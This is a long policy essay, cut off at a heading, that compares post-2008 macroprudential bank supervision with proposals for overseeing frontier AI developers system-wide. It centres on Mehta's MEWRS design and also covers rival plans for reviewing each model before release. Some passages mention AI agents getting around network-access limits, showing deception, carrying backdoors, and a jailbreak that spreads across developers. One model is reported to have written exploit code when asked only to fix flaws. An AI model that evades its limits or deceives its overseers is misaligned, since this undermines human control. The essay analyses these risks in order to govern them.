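# Macroprudential financial supervision as a model for overseeing AI risk across developers

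## What financial supervisors changed after 2008

Macroprudential supervision covers the financial system as a whole, including how firms affect one another. Governments took it up in earnest after the 2008 crisis, adding it to the older microprudential supervision, which checks whether each bank or insurer is safe on its own. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a council of regulators and a research office to support it, and required large banks to undergo regular stress tests, which estimate what a severe but plausible scenario would do to a firm.

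The companies that build the most capable AI models, and their regulators, judge safety mostly one model at a time, which is closer to the older arrangement in finance. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that this leaves AI roughly where banking stood before 2008, and he proposes a second, system-wide layer of oversight modeled on the financial one. Whether AI needs such a layer depends partly on the fairly specific problem that supervisors built the financial one to solve.

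### Two ways to supervise banks

*The term "macroprudential"* (Clement, 2010) traces the word to work on international bank lending in the late 1970s at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves central banks, and notes that people rarely used it before 2008. Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the BIS, gave it a precise meaning in September 2000, when he offered two deliberately stark definitions at an international conference of bank supervisors.

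In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000) defined the microprudential aim as limiting the chance that any individual institution fails. He thought this made most sense as a way to protect depositors. The macroprudential aim is to limit the cost of financial distress to the whole economy. He cited IMF estimates that the direct cost of banking crises had exceeded 10% of GDP in more than a dozen cases over the previous 15 years. He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs, while a microprudential one gives each security separate and equal weight.

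Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, turned the distinction between microprudential and macroprudential supervision into something closer to a method in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003). In his account, a microprudential supervisor works from the bottom up. She sets each bank's requirements by that bank's own risk, and the risk of the whole system is just the sum. A macroprudential supervisor works from the top down. She first decides how large a loss the whole system can be allowed to run, then sets each bank's requirements by how much that bank adds to it. To do this, she has to know which banks would lose money at the same time, which a microprudential supervisor can ignore.

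Macroprudential supervision also changes which checks are useful. Supervisors often compare a bank with its peers, and Crockett pointed out that this assumes the average is right. A bank that takes about as much risk as its peers looks fine even when all of them are taking too much.

A strict microprudentialist believes that the financial system is stable so long as every institution in it is sound. Crockett objected that supervisors who act on this belief may do too much, because an economy can live with the occasional bank failure and preventing every one weakens market discipline. They may also achieve too little, because it matters how each bank stays sound. In a recession, it is sensible for any single bank to tighten its lending, but if all of them do, the recession gets worse and so do the loans already on their books. According to Borio, microprudential supervisors treat risk as coming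 from outside the banks, while macroprudential supervisors treat it as partly the result of what the banks themselves do.

### Five banks and one bond

In a hypothetical example, five banks each hold 100 worth of the same bond. Each has 5 of equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and owes the other 95 to depositors and lenders. Each aims to keep equity at 5% of its assets, by choice or because its regulator requires it.

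The bond loses 2% of its value. Every bank now holds 98 of bonds against the same 95 of debt, so its equity falls to 3, about 3.1% of assets. At a 5% ratio, equity of 3 can support only 60 of assets, so a bank that raises no new equity must sell 38 of bonds and use the proceeds to pay down debt.

Now suppose that every 100 of sales lowers the bond's price by 1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the banks sell before the price moves. The damage to a bank then depends on how many others are selling.

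| | One bank sells | All five sell |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 38 | 190 |
| Further fall in price | 0.38% | 1.9% |
| Further loss to each selling bank, on the 60 it keeps | 0.23 | 1.14 |
| Equity left in each selling bank | 2.77 | 1.86 |
| Equity ratio | 4.6% | 3.2% |

A supervisor who visited any one of these banks would find a sound plan to sell 38 of bonds and get back to 5%. A bank that sold alone would nearly get there. When all five sell, they end up at 3.2%, hardly better than before, and must sell again. If they keep following the same rule, each settles at about 26 of bonds and 1.3 of equity. The original shock cost each bank 2, and the selling costs it another 1.7. Supervisors call this further damage, which comes from the way firms react to the first shock, second-round effects.

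No bank in the example has made a mistake. Suppose one bank sells, while the other four have raised new equity and so don't have to. The seller loses 0.23 on the bonds it keeps. The other four hold 98 each of the same bond and lose 0.37 each, or about 1.5 in total, so most of the cost of the sale falls on banks that had no say in it.

*A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) bases its account of the crisis on this point. A bank with too little equity can repair its ratio by raising money or by shrinking, and a microprudential regulator has no reason to prefer either, since both make the bank safe again. In the example, 2 of fresh equity per bank would have restored the 5% ratio without any asset sales. When a single bank is in trouble, shrinking does little harm because healthier rivals take over its business. When many banks shrink together,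 they cut lending to ordinary companies or sell the same assets in a fire sale, and each makes the other worse. If a distressed security is so cheap that it yields 20%, a bank has little reason to make a new loan at a lower rate.

Once a bank is in serious trouble, its shareholders would rather shrink it than raise new equity, because much of the benefit of that equity goes to existing creditors. In good times, short-term debt is cheaper than equity, and banks have no reason to count the losses their future fire sales would inflict on others with the same assets, so they carry more debt than is best for society. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein stress that none of this depends on deposit insurance, the usual justification for regulating banks one by one.

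The arithmetic is a small case of a model that Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011), in *Vulnerable Banks*, built for real balance sheets. In their model a bank's sales equal its assets, times its ratio of debt to equity, times its loss. Here that is 100 × 19 × 2%, or 38. For many banks and many kinds of asset the same chain becomes

$$R_2 = (M L M' B A)\,R_1$$

where $R_1$ lists each bank's first loss as a share of its assets and $R_2$ the further loss that the selling causes. Reading from the right, $A$ (the size of each bank) and $B$ (its debt-to-equity ratio) turn losses into sales, $M'$ sorts the sales by asset, $L$ turns them into price falls, and $M$, the make-up of each bank's portfolio, carries those falls back to every bank that holds the assets. Multiplying by the bracket again gives the next round.

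In the model, the banks most likely to suffer damage are not necessarily those most likely to cause it. A small bank with heavy debts may be very exposed to other banks' fire sales but sell too little to hurt others. When Greenwood and his co-authors ran the model on European banks in the sovereign debt crisis of 2010–11, modest injections of equity cut the sector's vulnerability to forced selling by more than half, provided the money went to the right banks among those that spread the most damage. Eisenbach and Duarte (2015) later used the same framework to track the vulnerability of US banks and broker-dealers over time.

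The results depend on the assumptions. Greenwood and colleagues assume that banks always sell assets to return to a fixed debt ratio, a rule they call "admittedly simplistic", and the 1% price fall in the example is invented. In a market with plenty of outside buyers, the fall would be close to zero and the five banks would be about as safe together as apart. The direction of the effect is less in doubt. *The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) describes banks selling into falling markets and cutting credit at the same time in 2008, and cites an estimate that new loans to large borrowers fell by 79% between mid-2007 and late 2008.

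### Risk over time and risk across firms

The example starts with five banks already holding the same bond on thin equity, so it leaves out the first of two kinds of system-wide risk, the kind that builds up over time. In a boom, asset prices rise, losses are few, and banks lend more against collateral that keeps gaining value. Crockett observed that the usual indicators of risk are lowest near the peak, when hindsight shows the danger was greatest. He thought it more helpful to say that risk grows in the boom and becomes apparent in the slump. Competition makes it hard for any one bank to hold back. Borio doubted that a bank manager would accept a sure loss of market share today for a distant hope of winning it back in a future slump.

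The remedy is therefore to make banks build up reserves in good times and let them draw on these in bad times. The build-up might also restrain the boom somewhat, according to a VoxEU column written during the crisis. Supervisors find this approach hard to apply because, according to Borio, people are fairly good at telling which of two borrowers is riskier but poor at telling whether the whole system is riskier than it was three years ago.

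The second kind is the way risk is spread across firms at a given moment. Its two main sources are common exposures and contagion. A common exposure is something several firms hold or depend on, like the bond in the example, so one shock hits them all. Contagion is the spread of a failure from one firm to another. The two can work together, as in a fire sale, where one bank's distress reaches another only because both own the same asset.

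Kress and Zhang illustrate the difference with two firms that got into trouble in the same month. The insurer AIG had promised to pay other institutions if mortgage assets lost value, and by early September 2008 it owed $10 billion to just six of them. Officials feared the simplest form of contagion, in which AIG's failure to pay its debts would cause these firms to fail too. The rescue eventually exceeded $182 billion. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, and creditors immediately pulled back from Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. None of the three was among Lehman's thirty largest unsecured creditors, but their businesses were similar to Lehman's, and investors took its failure as a sign that they might be in trouble too.

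Five years before Lehman failed, Borio argued that common exposures mattered more than direct links between firms. He accepted that a single failure can spread, and gave Herstatt in 1974 and Barings as possible instances. But he thought such cases were far less significant than the crises in Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia, where many banks had made the same bet on the same economy. He relied more on his reading of history than on measurement, though he cites one study of Austrian banks as support, and AIG shows that direct links can matter a great deal. Still, his argument is relevant to any other industry that might borrow the idea, because firms can fail together without owing one another anything.

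### The council, the data office and the stress tests

This way of thinking led to three American institutions. Kress and Zhang doubt that the result should be called macroprudential, but the purpose of each institution is clear enough.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings the heads of the federal financial regulators together under the Treasury Secretary. Before 2008 each agency watched its own set of firms, and none was responsible for watching the whole financial system. Congress told FSOC to identify risks to the stability of the financial system, to respond to new threats, and to discourage the belief that the government will always rescue large firms. It also gave the council the power of designation, which means formally deciding that a firm is important enough to the system to face stricter rules. Congress intended this power for companies such as AIG, which had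 escaped bank supervision because they were not banks.

The Office of Financial Research (OFR), inside the Treasury, exists to collect and analyse data for FSOC. A regulator with figures for only one bank cannot tell whether four others hold the same bond. Somebody has to put figures from many firms into a common form and aggregate them into a measure of the risk the firms pose together.

Coordinated stress tests apply one scenario to many banks at once. The Federal Reserve and other regulators ran the first in 2009 on the 19 largest US bank holding companies, to find out whether each had enough capital to keep lending through a deeper recession and, if not, how much more it needed. Dodd-Frank then made such tests an ongoing requirement, so that regulators could learn before a crisis whether large banks could all withstand the same shock.

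### One model, one company

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each of these companies has published a safety framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. The frameworks follow broadly the same procedure. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back.

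By Borio's criteria this is microprudential. The company sets its precautions from the bottom up, by what its own model can do, to decide whether that model is safe enough to use or release. It can decide this without knowing whether four rivals' models share a weakness with its own, much as the bank supervisor could approve a plan to sell 38 of bonds without asking what the other banks had planned. Mehta likewise says that capability tests and scaling policies in general concern individual models or release decisions. He is arguing for a system-wide proposal, which gives him a reason to draw this distinction sharply, but he seems right on this point.

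The tests themselves may still be the right tool. Crockett insisted that the two kinds of supervision differ far more in their aims and their assumptions about how trouble arises than in their instruments. A supervisor can set each bank's capital requirements with the whole financial system in mind. In principle, somebody could do the same with a developer's test results. But a developer working only from its own framework has neither the other companies' results nor any duty to look for them.

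The EU AI Act places duties on models with "systemic risk", but it does not fill this gap because it uses the term differently from finance. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that the system as a whole stops working. In the Act, it is large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks), through their reach or through serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. One model can carry that risk by itself, and the duties also apply to individual models. The provider must evaluate the model, test it against adversaries and report serious incidents, which Mehta lists as the Act's main requirements under Article 55.

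A risk can be systemic in one sense but not the other. If one company's model gave a novice working instructions for a pathogen, that would be a systemic risk under the Act even if every other developer's model refused. In Mehta's example of the reverse, someone finds a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) on one company's system, and it works on similar systems at other companies before any of them can finish an internal review. Each model might have passed its own company's tests, but a financial supervisor would notice that they all failed at the same time.

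## The case for a system-wide supervisor of frontier AI developers

The idea of an AI counterpart to macroprudential supervision predates Mehta's paper. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) argued for "technoprudentialism", meaning finding and reducing AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation. Ian Bremmer runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and at that time headed another AI company, Inflection AI. Their main model was the Financial Stability Board (FSB), in which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators from around the world look for weak points in the financial system and coordinate national authorities' responses.

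### A stability board for AI

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country, company or model, because a dangerous model is easy to copy and a single one could do serious harm. Cutting greenhouse gases, by contrast, depends on everyone's combined efforts, so one country's failure does limited harm. If they are right about AI, supervising nine out of ten developers would remove much less than nine-tenths of the risk.

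The weakest-link argument supports covering every developer, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone needs to study how developers affect one another. It differs in this from the argument from the five banks and the bond, where every bank was sound and the harm came from their acting together.

"The AI Power Paradox," a 2023 Foreign Affairs article by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, proposed three new bodies. A scientific panel would establish the facts about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. A second body, modeled on arms control, would restrain competition between the United States and China. The third, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would pool expertise from national regulators, look for vulnerabilities, and coordinate the response to an AI crisis to limit its spread. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, treating them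 as systemically important, as supervisors treat the largest banks, and stop them from escaping rules by choosing where to register.

The board would also be responsible for open models, which anyone can download. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous one, the board would have the authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. This authority goes well beyond the assessment and coordination for which Bremmer and Suleyman praise the FSB.

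They leave most of the design open. They don't say who would sit on the board, what information companies would have to give it, how it would measure a vulnerability, or what would make a company systemically important. They also don't say which law would let an international body remove a file from a server in a member country. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) restates the plan on a single page without filling these gaps. Bremmer and Suleyman returned to the subject four months later in an IMF magazine article, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), but offered only five general principles "as a start" and didn't mention the board.

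Rival powers might not join such a system. Bremmer argues in GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* that the United States, China and Europe already work together in the FSB and the IMF despite their conflicts, because global finance is too important to let it break. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) describes such governance as "above" geopolitics. The comparison with finance seems optimistic. A banking crash hurts both sides, whereas the original essay describes Washington and Beijing as seeing AI as a zero-sum contest, in which each fears the other's lead more than the technology.

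Few people have developed the idea since. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposed global bodies by the legal research group LawAI, found relatively few proposals for stabilization and emergency response. It also said that an international body might react too slowly once a dangerous system was in use. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange and several supporting bodies, but no stability board. Global Partners Digital (2024) thought the result felt more like a "plug-in" than the ambitious intervention promised in the UN's interim report.

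### From a warning to a response

Mehta proposes a far more detailed design, the Macro-Prudential Early Warning and Response System (MEWRS), which is national rather than global. Each country would have its own coordinator, and the coordinators would share a reporting format, much as national bank supervisors apply standards set by the Basel Committee.

MEWRS is only a proposal. Mehta is the sole author, he reports no experiments, and his thresholds are illustrative. His paper appears to be a workshop paper, which usually means a lighter review than the main conference requires. A notice on the first page gives the main proceedings of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but Mehta thanks the reviewers of TAIGR, which Soder and Wei describe as an ICML workshop in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*.

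Mehta begins with two gaps. Developers and researchers have become better at discovering dangerous capabilities, but their discoveries don't reliably reach anyone who can act on them. And nobody manages risks that build up across several companies.

The first layer of MEWRS mainly addresses the first gap. It adapts a 2024 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists with the roles of finder, coordinator and defender. If an outside tester discovered how to make a developer's internal research agent ignore the limits on its network access, the tester's report would take the following route.

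1. The tester is the finder, and sends a structured report to the coordinator, a government clearing house. A company's own evaluators, independent researchers and government testers could also be finders. They would report dangerous dual-use capabilities, signs of autonomy or loss of control, security breaches such as a stolen model, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors.
2. The report states how widely the company uses the system, sets out the evidence, describes the security around it and gives its current risk scores. The format is meant to let the government act without seeing trade secrets.
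3. The coordinator ranks the report by how much damage the system could do, whether the breach is confirmed or only possible, and whether similar reports have come from other developers.
4. The coordinator passes it to one of four working groups of defenders: cyber, biological and chemical, loss of control, or model theft and sabotage. The group follows a plan agreed in advance, which might mean isolating the system, revoking access or coordinating disclosure. It takes the most extreme cases to the National Security Council.

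The check for similar reports elsewhere makes this more than an incident hotline. A developer that finds the weakness in its own agent can fix it, but has no way of knowing that the same trick worked on a rival's agent. The agreed plans settle who is responsible before an incident occurs. The working groups would include government evaluators, outside experts and rotating staff from the developers, who would have to step aside when a report concerned their own employer.

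Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot and turn it into law later, which may be the weaker part of the plan. At an event on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

### Requirements that rise with risk

The second layer of MEWRS requires precautions that serve as a buffer, as equity does for a bank: stricter network isolation, fewer tools for the model, limits on how fast a deployment can grow, more frequent audits and independent evaluation. Deployments with higher risk scores need more of these precautions. The score is based on three metrics, which measure how much damage a model could do, how thoroughly people have tested it, and how steadily it behaves under pressure.

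The basic requirement is based on a developer's record over weeks to a few quarters, so the developer gains little from looking good on a single day. But if a model crosses a declared threshold in a dangerous-capability test, the controls tighten immediately.

On its own, this layer would be microprudential, because Mehta computes the three metrics for each model separately. In his account, the macroprudential part consists of aggregating the scores across developers, monitoring links between developers, and applying two rules that depend on a developer's place in the sector or on the sector's overall pace. MEWRS still doesn't go as far as Borio's top-down method for banks, because it sets no limit on the risk of the sector as a whole. Two developers whose models share a weakness don't automatically face a higher requirement than two whose models fail independently.

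### Why start inside the companies

MEWRS covers only the systems that developers use for their own research, testing and production work. Mehta gives three reasons. First, the most capable versions of a model often run inside a company before anyone outside can use them. Second, these internal versions are among the least regulated, because most product rules take effect on release. The EU AI Act does place some duties on developers before a model reaches the market, but tools that a company never intends to sell are largely outside any formal regime. Third, a pilot limited to internal systems would avoid regulating released products twice and would begin where developers have the most direct control. Released products could follow in a second phase.

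These are good reasons to look inside the companies, but they fit awkwardly with his leading example, a jailbreak that works on several developers' systems before any of them can respond. An outsider with a jailbreak mostly threatens products that outsiders can reach. Attackers can also plant instructions in web pages or outside software that an internal agent uses, but the first phase would miss the more familiar attacks on publicly available products.

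### Six borrowings from bank supervision

Mehta describes six "Basel III mechanisms" and gives each an AI counterpart. Basel III is the set of international bank rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. The label is a little loose, since living wills come from Dodd-Frank and related international standards, and the technical expertise of central banks isn't a rule. He says he is copying what each mechanism does rather than its exact form.

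The first is the capital buffer. Under Basel III, the equity a bank needs depends on how risky its assets are. A loan to an unrated company typically counts in full toward the total used to set the requirement, while a bond from the bank's own government can count as zero. MEWRS would similarly require more testing and more independent auditing for riskier deployments. Mehta finds no full equivalent for AI today. Developers' safety frameworks already tie precautions to capabilities, but each company picks its own scale. A common scale would let a supervisor compare risks across developers and add them up.

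He next borrows the tiers for important institutions. Supervisors require the world's largest and most connected banks to hold extra equity, starting at 1% of risk-weighted assets, because their failure would hurt everyone else. MEWRS would similarly designate a developer as a Systemically Important AI Institution if its capabilities, its share of computing power or the number of systems that depend on it meant that its failure or compromise would affect the whole AI ecosystem. Major providers of computing power could also face the strictest standards, while small projects would have little paperwork.

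The closest existing counterpart to Mehta's category is the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but Mehta would classify companies rather than models. A developer with several unremarkable models deeply embedded in hospitals, banks and power companies might fall outside the Act's category but still qualify for Mehta's. BasisPoint Insight's *The Rise of Tech Companies and Global Financial Stability Risks* traces a forerunner of the idea, "Systemically Important Technological Institutions", to a 2020 proposal by Carl Öhman and a co-author.

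Deciding which developers to supervise is harder. An article in Lawfare contrasts a minimum amount of training compute, as in the EU AI Act, with combined financial triggers for the whole company, which Anthropic has suggested. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also prefers to regulate large developers rather than models or uses, and cites finance and insurance as precedents. None of these tests directly measures how much others would suffer if the company failed, which is what macroprudential supervisors care about.

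*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) comes closer, in a narrower setting, by proposing a charge that rises with the concentration of users on a shared model, like the extra equity required of the largest banks. The reason is that when many financial firms run AI agents on the same underlying model, each new user makes that model a more tempting target for attackers but doesn't pay for the added risk to the others. MEWRS could adopt a similar charge, which would be based on common exposure itself instead of using size as a proxy.

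Disclosure is the most familiar of the six. Basel's rules make banks publish standard information about their risks, so that investors and rivals can judge them. AI developers would likewise publish their compute use, safety-test results and numbers of incidents. The EU AI Act already has duties on documentation, transparency and incident reporting, companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and many publish a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) with each release. But there is no standard form that every developer has to fill in, so outsiders can't easily compare the numbers.

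A living will is a large bank's plan for its own orderly failure. Writing one can reveal unnoticed dependencies, such as a subsidiary that runs the payment systems for all the others. AI developers would write similar plans for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and would have to ask what else would stop working if the model were turned off. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework replaced commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports, and he takes this as a reason to require a formal plan.

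Technical capacity, the last feature borrowed from financial supervision, is already the most developed. Central banks employ people who can check a bank's figures. An AI supervisor would need machine-learning experts to check developers' claims in the same way, and the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office all have some. Mehta proposes extending and formalizing their work.

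The remaining mechanism, the counter-cyclical buffer, is where MEWRS departs furthest from anything that AI developers or regulators now do.

### Stricter rules when progress speeds up

In banking, the counter-cyclical buffer is extra equity that regulators can require during a credit boom, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and release in a slump. Regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide, which is total lending to households and companies as a share of GDP, minus its long-run trend. Under the Basel guideline, the buffer starts when the gap passes 2 percentage points and rises evenly to its maximum at 10. If lending is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points and the guideline suggests a buffer of 1.25%. Regulators may depart from the formula, which is called guided discretion.

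The AI version replaces the credit boom with a surge in capabilities. Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the designated developers' combined damage score has been rising. A model's damage score is its training compute multiplied by ratings for its autonomy and reach. He adds two quicker signals: how often models cross declared danger thresholds, and how fast results on standard tests of AI agents are improving. Requirements would tighten across the sector when the index rises and relax when progress slows. The coordinator would keep the final decision but would have to justify it publicly against the index.

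Competition makes a sector-wide rule attractive. AI developers are in much the same position as Borio's bank managers. Shlomit Wagman argues in Fortune (2026) that a company that slows down when its rival doesn't loses ground, so no company has enough reason to go first. A requirement that tightens for all the leading developers at once reduces that penalty. Of the arguments for supervising developers together, this is probably the hardest to answer with better rules for each company's own models, unless a regulator imposes those rules on everyone and adjusts them to the sector's pace.

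The index needs work. Mehta gives no counterpart to the 2 and 10 points in the Basel guideline, so it is unclear what reading should trigger a tighter rule or how much tighter the rule should be. Another problem is that he rates autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, and reach relative to the most widely deployed. If every developer's agents became more autonomous together, their ratings might barely change, and the main part of the index would miss much of the kind of change it is meant to detect. The two quicker signals might still pick it up.

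He accepts that the index can't separate real technical progress from competitive racing. The credit-to-GDP gap has the same weakness, since it doesn't distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth in a country's financial system. He thinks both measures are valuable because they force an open decision against a common number.

Relaxing the rules also has a different purpose in each case. Banks use the released equity to absorb losses in a slump, but a pause in AI progress brings no comparable losses. Mehta favors relaxing AI rules mostly for political reasons, arguing that rules that visibly loosen in calmer periods are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

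### What a coordinator would look for

Supervisors of banks look at what firms owe each other and what they own in common. MEWRS lists AI counterparts, which Mehta calls interlinkage channels:

- shared model architectures and checkpoints (saved versions of a trained model)
- overlapping sources of training data
- the same cloud and computing providers
- the same test suites and agent software
- the same outside tools
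- staff who move between developers

Most of these are common exposures rather than routes for contagion. If two developers rent from the same cloud provider, a breach there can harm both. If they rely on the same test suite, both may miss the same flaw and feel confident for the same reason. Like the banks in Borio's account, developers can be harmed together without owing one another anything if they depend on enough of the same things.

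The coordinator would raise a correlation signal when, for example, the same class of jailbreak worked at two or more developers within one reporting period, or several developers crossed the same danger threshold at about the same time. No single company could see either pattern from its own records. Mehta concedes that the argument so far rests on the coordinator's vantage point, and that nobody has demonstrated its ability to detect these patterns. Bank supervisors needed decades of regulatory reporting before they could measure how connected the largest banks were, and nobody yet collects the equivalent figures for AI. He proposes testing the idea with exercises in which teams simulate a theft by an insider, a compromised training pipeline or a surge in capabilities at several developers, and time the response.

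A supervisor with this much information about every leading developer could misuse that information. Mehta worries that a government might use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish companies that had fallen out of favor. He would restrict by law what officials may do with the data, keep model weights and user data out of the reports, let courts review designations, and make the scheme lapse unless legislators renewed it. He admits that these measures would reduce the danger but not remove it.

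### How much power other proposals would give

Gerety (2024) told the House of Representatives that the main authorities of FSOC, the American council that MEWRS partly copies, are "quite limited in scope". FSOC can make recommendations to Congress and its own members, require reports from financial companies, and designate nonbank companies and market utilities for stricter supervision. The Federal Reserve then supervises the designated nonbanks. An exact copy of FSOC for AI would therefore need a second agency with the power to supervise the developers it designated.

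The best-known industry plans instead focus on strong powers over individual models, with little attention to the sector as a whole. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like FINRA, the private organization that polices American brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the body and at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of entering the US market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models.

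| Proposal | What the body would examine | Strongest power | Looks across developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board (Bremmer and Suleyman) | Threats to geopolitical stability from AI | Take down a dangerous open model, or direct a government to | Yes, by unspecified means |
| MEWRS (Mehta) | Developers' internal systems | Tighten controls on a deployment, once the voluntary pilot becomes law | Yes |
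| Standards body (Hassabis, in TechCentral) | Each frontier model before release | Eventually, keep a model that fails off the US market | Not in its stated task |
| Federal agency (Amodei, in TechCentral) | Frontier models | Block an unsafe model | Not in its stated task |
| Charge on shared models (*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*) | Models that many financial firms rely on | Cap or charge for concentration | Yes, within finance |

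The two kinds of proposal may be closer than they appear in the table. A standards body that tested every frontier model would already hold many of the results that a system-wide supervisor needs, but it would have no instruction to compare them and no power to act on its findings. It would still matter who ran such a body. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight.

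Other proposals would supply information and leave the powers to someone else, which makes them closer to the OFR than to FSOC. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, presents an observatory as a step that countries could agree on before more serious regulation. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI, track changes in its capabilities and give policymakers reliable information. Hadfield (2026) recommends a registration regime for frontier models, along with markets in which private companies supply regulatory services. Mehta thinks his coordinator could work alongside such markets, collecting the private regulators' reports and combining them into sector-wide measures. All of this depends on access, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*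 points out that evaluators now get it at each company's discretion, one release at a time.

Existing financial bodies have treated AI mainly as a danger to finance or a tool for it. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* gathers banks, technology companies and regulators under FSOC to discuss how financial institutions use AI. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) warned FSOC's chair about the debt AI companies are taking on to build data centers. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, addressed the models themselves in *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). He told G20 finance ministers and central bankers that the cyber threat from these models was growing, according to *Financial Watchdog Calls for Global Action on AI Cyber Risks* (Cullen, 2026).

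Financial law may also offer the shortest route to designating an AI developer. The EU and the UK already have rules for "critical third parties", outside suppliers on which many financial firms depend. Regulators consider how important the service is, how easily firms could replace it and how many rely on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* finds that a model shared by many financial agents meets these criteria exactly, although no regime yet treats its provider as critical. Such a designation would cover a developer only as a supplier to finance, so financial regulators would not be responsible for a weakness that spread through hospitals or power grids.

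## The case for supervising one developer, or one sector of AI users, at a time

Officials and AI companies spent much of 2026 on plans that need no supervisor for the whole AI sector. Some of these plans would test each powerful model before its release. Others would leave developers alone and protect an industry that uses AI, usually finance. Some of their supporters' reasons for stopping short of what Mehta proposes are good.

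### A review before each release

The case for reviewing models one at a time rests on the view that most of the danger comes from a few frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of three AI leaders, including Hassabis and Amodei, and found that none of them wanted a broad crackdown and all three focused on the few frontier models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm. If they are right, a competent tester who can stop those models can remove most of the danger without studying how developers affect one another.

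Hassabis set out a plan that includes a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, posted on 14 July 2026. He is confident that people can solve the technical risks given enough time, but he thinks they don't have enough because of a commercial and geopolitical race.

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not anyone can download it. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
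2. The developer hands over a frontier model up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It also checks whether AI agents try to get around their safety limits or show signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before it can enter the US market. If a critical vulnerability comes to light after release, the developer works with the body to fix it.

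The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, who might otherwise tune their models to pass. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

Amodei's alternative is an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It could block a release from its first day, according to Axios, whereas Hassabis would begin with volunteers. The FAA certifies aircraft designs, but it also manages many aircraft at once through air traffic control. Amodei seems to be borrowing only the certification role.

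### Washington's version

In June 2026 an order from President Trump outlined a voluntary review system that US officials would build with AI companies. The same month, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took a much heavier approach, placing two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls within days of their launch.

According to TechCentral, the controls came about because Amazon researchers had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic had to turn both models off worldwide overnight and restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook.

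A month later Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. The plan was supposed to satisfy both banks worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised government orders. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what role the SEC would play.

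The SEC is an odd choice to oversee AI developers, but according to Fortune (2026), it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. Bessent's involvement is also notable because he chairs FSOC, yet he was backing a quite different part of financial regulation as the model for AI.

### What FINRA does and doesn't look at

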